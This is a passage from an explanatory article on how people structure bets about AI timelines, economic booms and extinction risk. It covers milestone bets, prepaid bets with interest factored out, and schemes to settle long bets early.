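3. They spend an agreed share of their working hours on his projects for five years, and he then spends the same share of his on theirs for the rest of his life.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to each. He would accept the first, though he would probably admit his mistake without being paid. He named a maximum of $4,000 for the second, at $1,000 an hour, but then said he might do it for free because researchers ought to understand each other's positions. He refused the third because he expected to achieve 10 to 100 times less on projects he didn't believe in.

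Kokotajlo recognised that the first trade lets the other person decide whether he was right and gives them a financial incentive to decide that he wasn't. The third is closest to a real bet, because each side gets the other's work in the years it considers most important, but it is also the hardest to arrange. A recorded conversation may be the best use of the money, since it can reveal a crux of the disagreement within two hours, while a prepaid bet takes years to settle and may reveal very little.

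### Bets on earlier signs

Two people who disagree about catastrophe can instead bet on something that would happen before it, while both could still use the money. The seven milestones that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu chose in 2022 had this advantage. One person who took the bet said he was predicting frightening progress towards runaway AI by the deadline, not runaway AI itself.

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* records that Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, about six years early, so any dispute over the mathematics olympiad's rules no longer matters. Barnett concluded that the bet had been bad even for someone who expected AGI fairly late. For example, the trend on the MMLU knowledge test already pointed above 90% within a few years, and 80% was not a very demanding score.

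Losing the bet didn't prove that catastrophe was near. Soon after offering it, Barnett wrote that he saw a huge gap between AI scoring well on benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. Disaster might also come before all seven milestones were met. The person whose warning had prompted the bet thought AI could become dangerous through software engineering alone, without learning to drive or wash dishes, so two of the milestones might not come first.

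A forecaster once offered Grilo a bet that was both prepaid and about an earlier sign. Grilo would pay $50,000 at once and get $75,000 back if AI couldn't automate a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The forecaster calculated the repayment roughly as:

$50,000 × 1.2 × 1.045^5.5

The last factor is interest at 4.5% a year, and the 1.2 is the premium for the risk that AI succeeds. If Grilo could earn 4.5% elsewhere, he would break even when the probability of AI succeeding was 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. Quoting interest separately makes the odds much easier to read than in Caplan's bets. Grilo declined because the stake was a large part of his savings. He also agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031 and doubted only that explosive growth would follow, so this sign didn't separate their views very well.

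Kokotajlo and colleagues had a similar problem after publishing *AI 2027*. Most of the bets people offered them depended mainly on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. They asked for bets on what would happen if there was one, which could test more of their scenario.

In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Besiroglu proposes a way to settle long bets early without needing a sign of how they will turn out. After about five years, both people tell a trusted intermediary their current odds. They can then settle according to how far the average has moved from the original odds. For example, suppose Anna pays Ben $20 for a contract that returns $100 if AI transforms the economy by 2050. Five years later, Anna reports 50% and Ben 20%. The average is 35%, so the contract is now worth $35 and Anna has gained $15.

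To discourage lying, each bettor must accept a sizeable new bet at the odds they report. If Anna believed 50% but reported 90% to raise the average, Ben could require her to bet at 90%.

One critic pointed out that money can change hands even if neither person has changed their mind. If Anna had believed 60% from the start and Ben 15%, the average would be 37.5% and Ben would owe her $17.50. Starting the bet at the midpoint between their true estimates would avoid this, but each has a reason to hide their estimate while negotiating.

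The procedure works less well for forecasts of extinction than for forecasts of dates and growth rates. A pessimist who exaggerates the chance of extinction can lose money on the new bet if the world survives, but a sceptic can report a chance of zero without risk, because they would lose the new bet only if everyone were dead.

People worried about AI could also bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on data centres. Suppose someone thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that they have an 80% chance of living to use their savings if it passes but only 40% if it doesn't. They should be willing to pay up to 18 cents from those savings for a contract that pays $1 if it passes, because they would win when they were more likely to be able to use the money. But a trader who saw them pay 18 cents would think they gave a moratorium a better chance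 than they did.

### Expecting a boom

People who expect a boom can hold shares that may rise with the economy, or set stakes in units of an index fund, as bruce suggests. Neither option helps people who expect extinction, because if they are right, they will not be alive to use their winnings.

Index-linked stakes could also help a sceptic in a prepaid bet. If AI made the world very rich without killing anyone, Caplan would win his bet with Colbourn, but $500 might be trivial to him by then. Repayment in shares would probably be worth more, though share prices might not rise in a boom.

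How much abundance reduces the value of winning a bet depends mostly on when the bet settles. Suppose that doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If MacAskill's income is 15% higher when he wins the growth bet, the $40,000 he wins will be worth about as much to him as $35,000 now. That raises the break-even probability for someone staking $10,000 from 20% to about 22%. If the same bet paid only after incomes had risen tenfold, the winnings would be worth as much as $4,000 now, and the break-even probability would be 71%. Someone who expects enormous growth should therefore prefer a bet that settles soon after the growth begins.

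Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky pays out after either a boom or a collapse. On the same assumption about income, the $5,000 would be worth about a quarter as much to Karnofsky if incomes quadrupled, and about twice as much if they halved. He would receive nothing if humanity went extinct.
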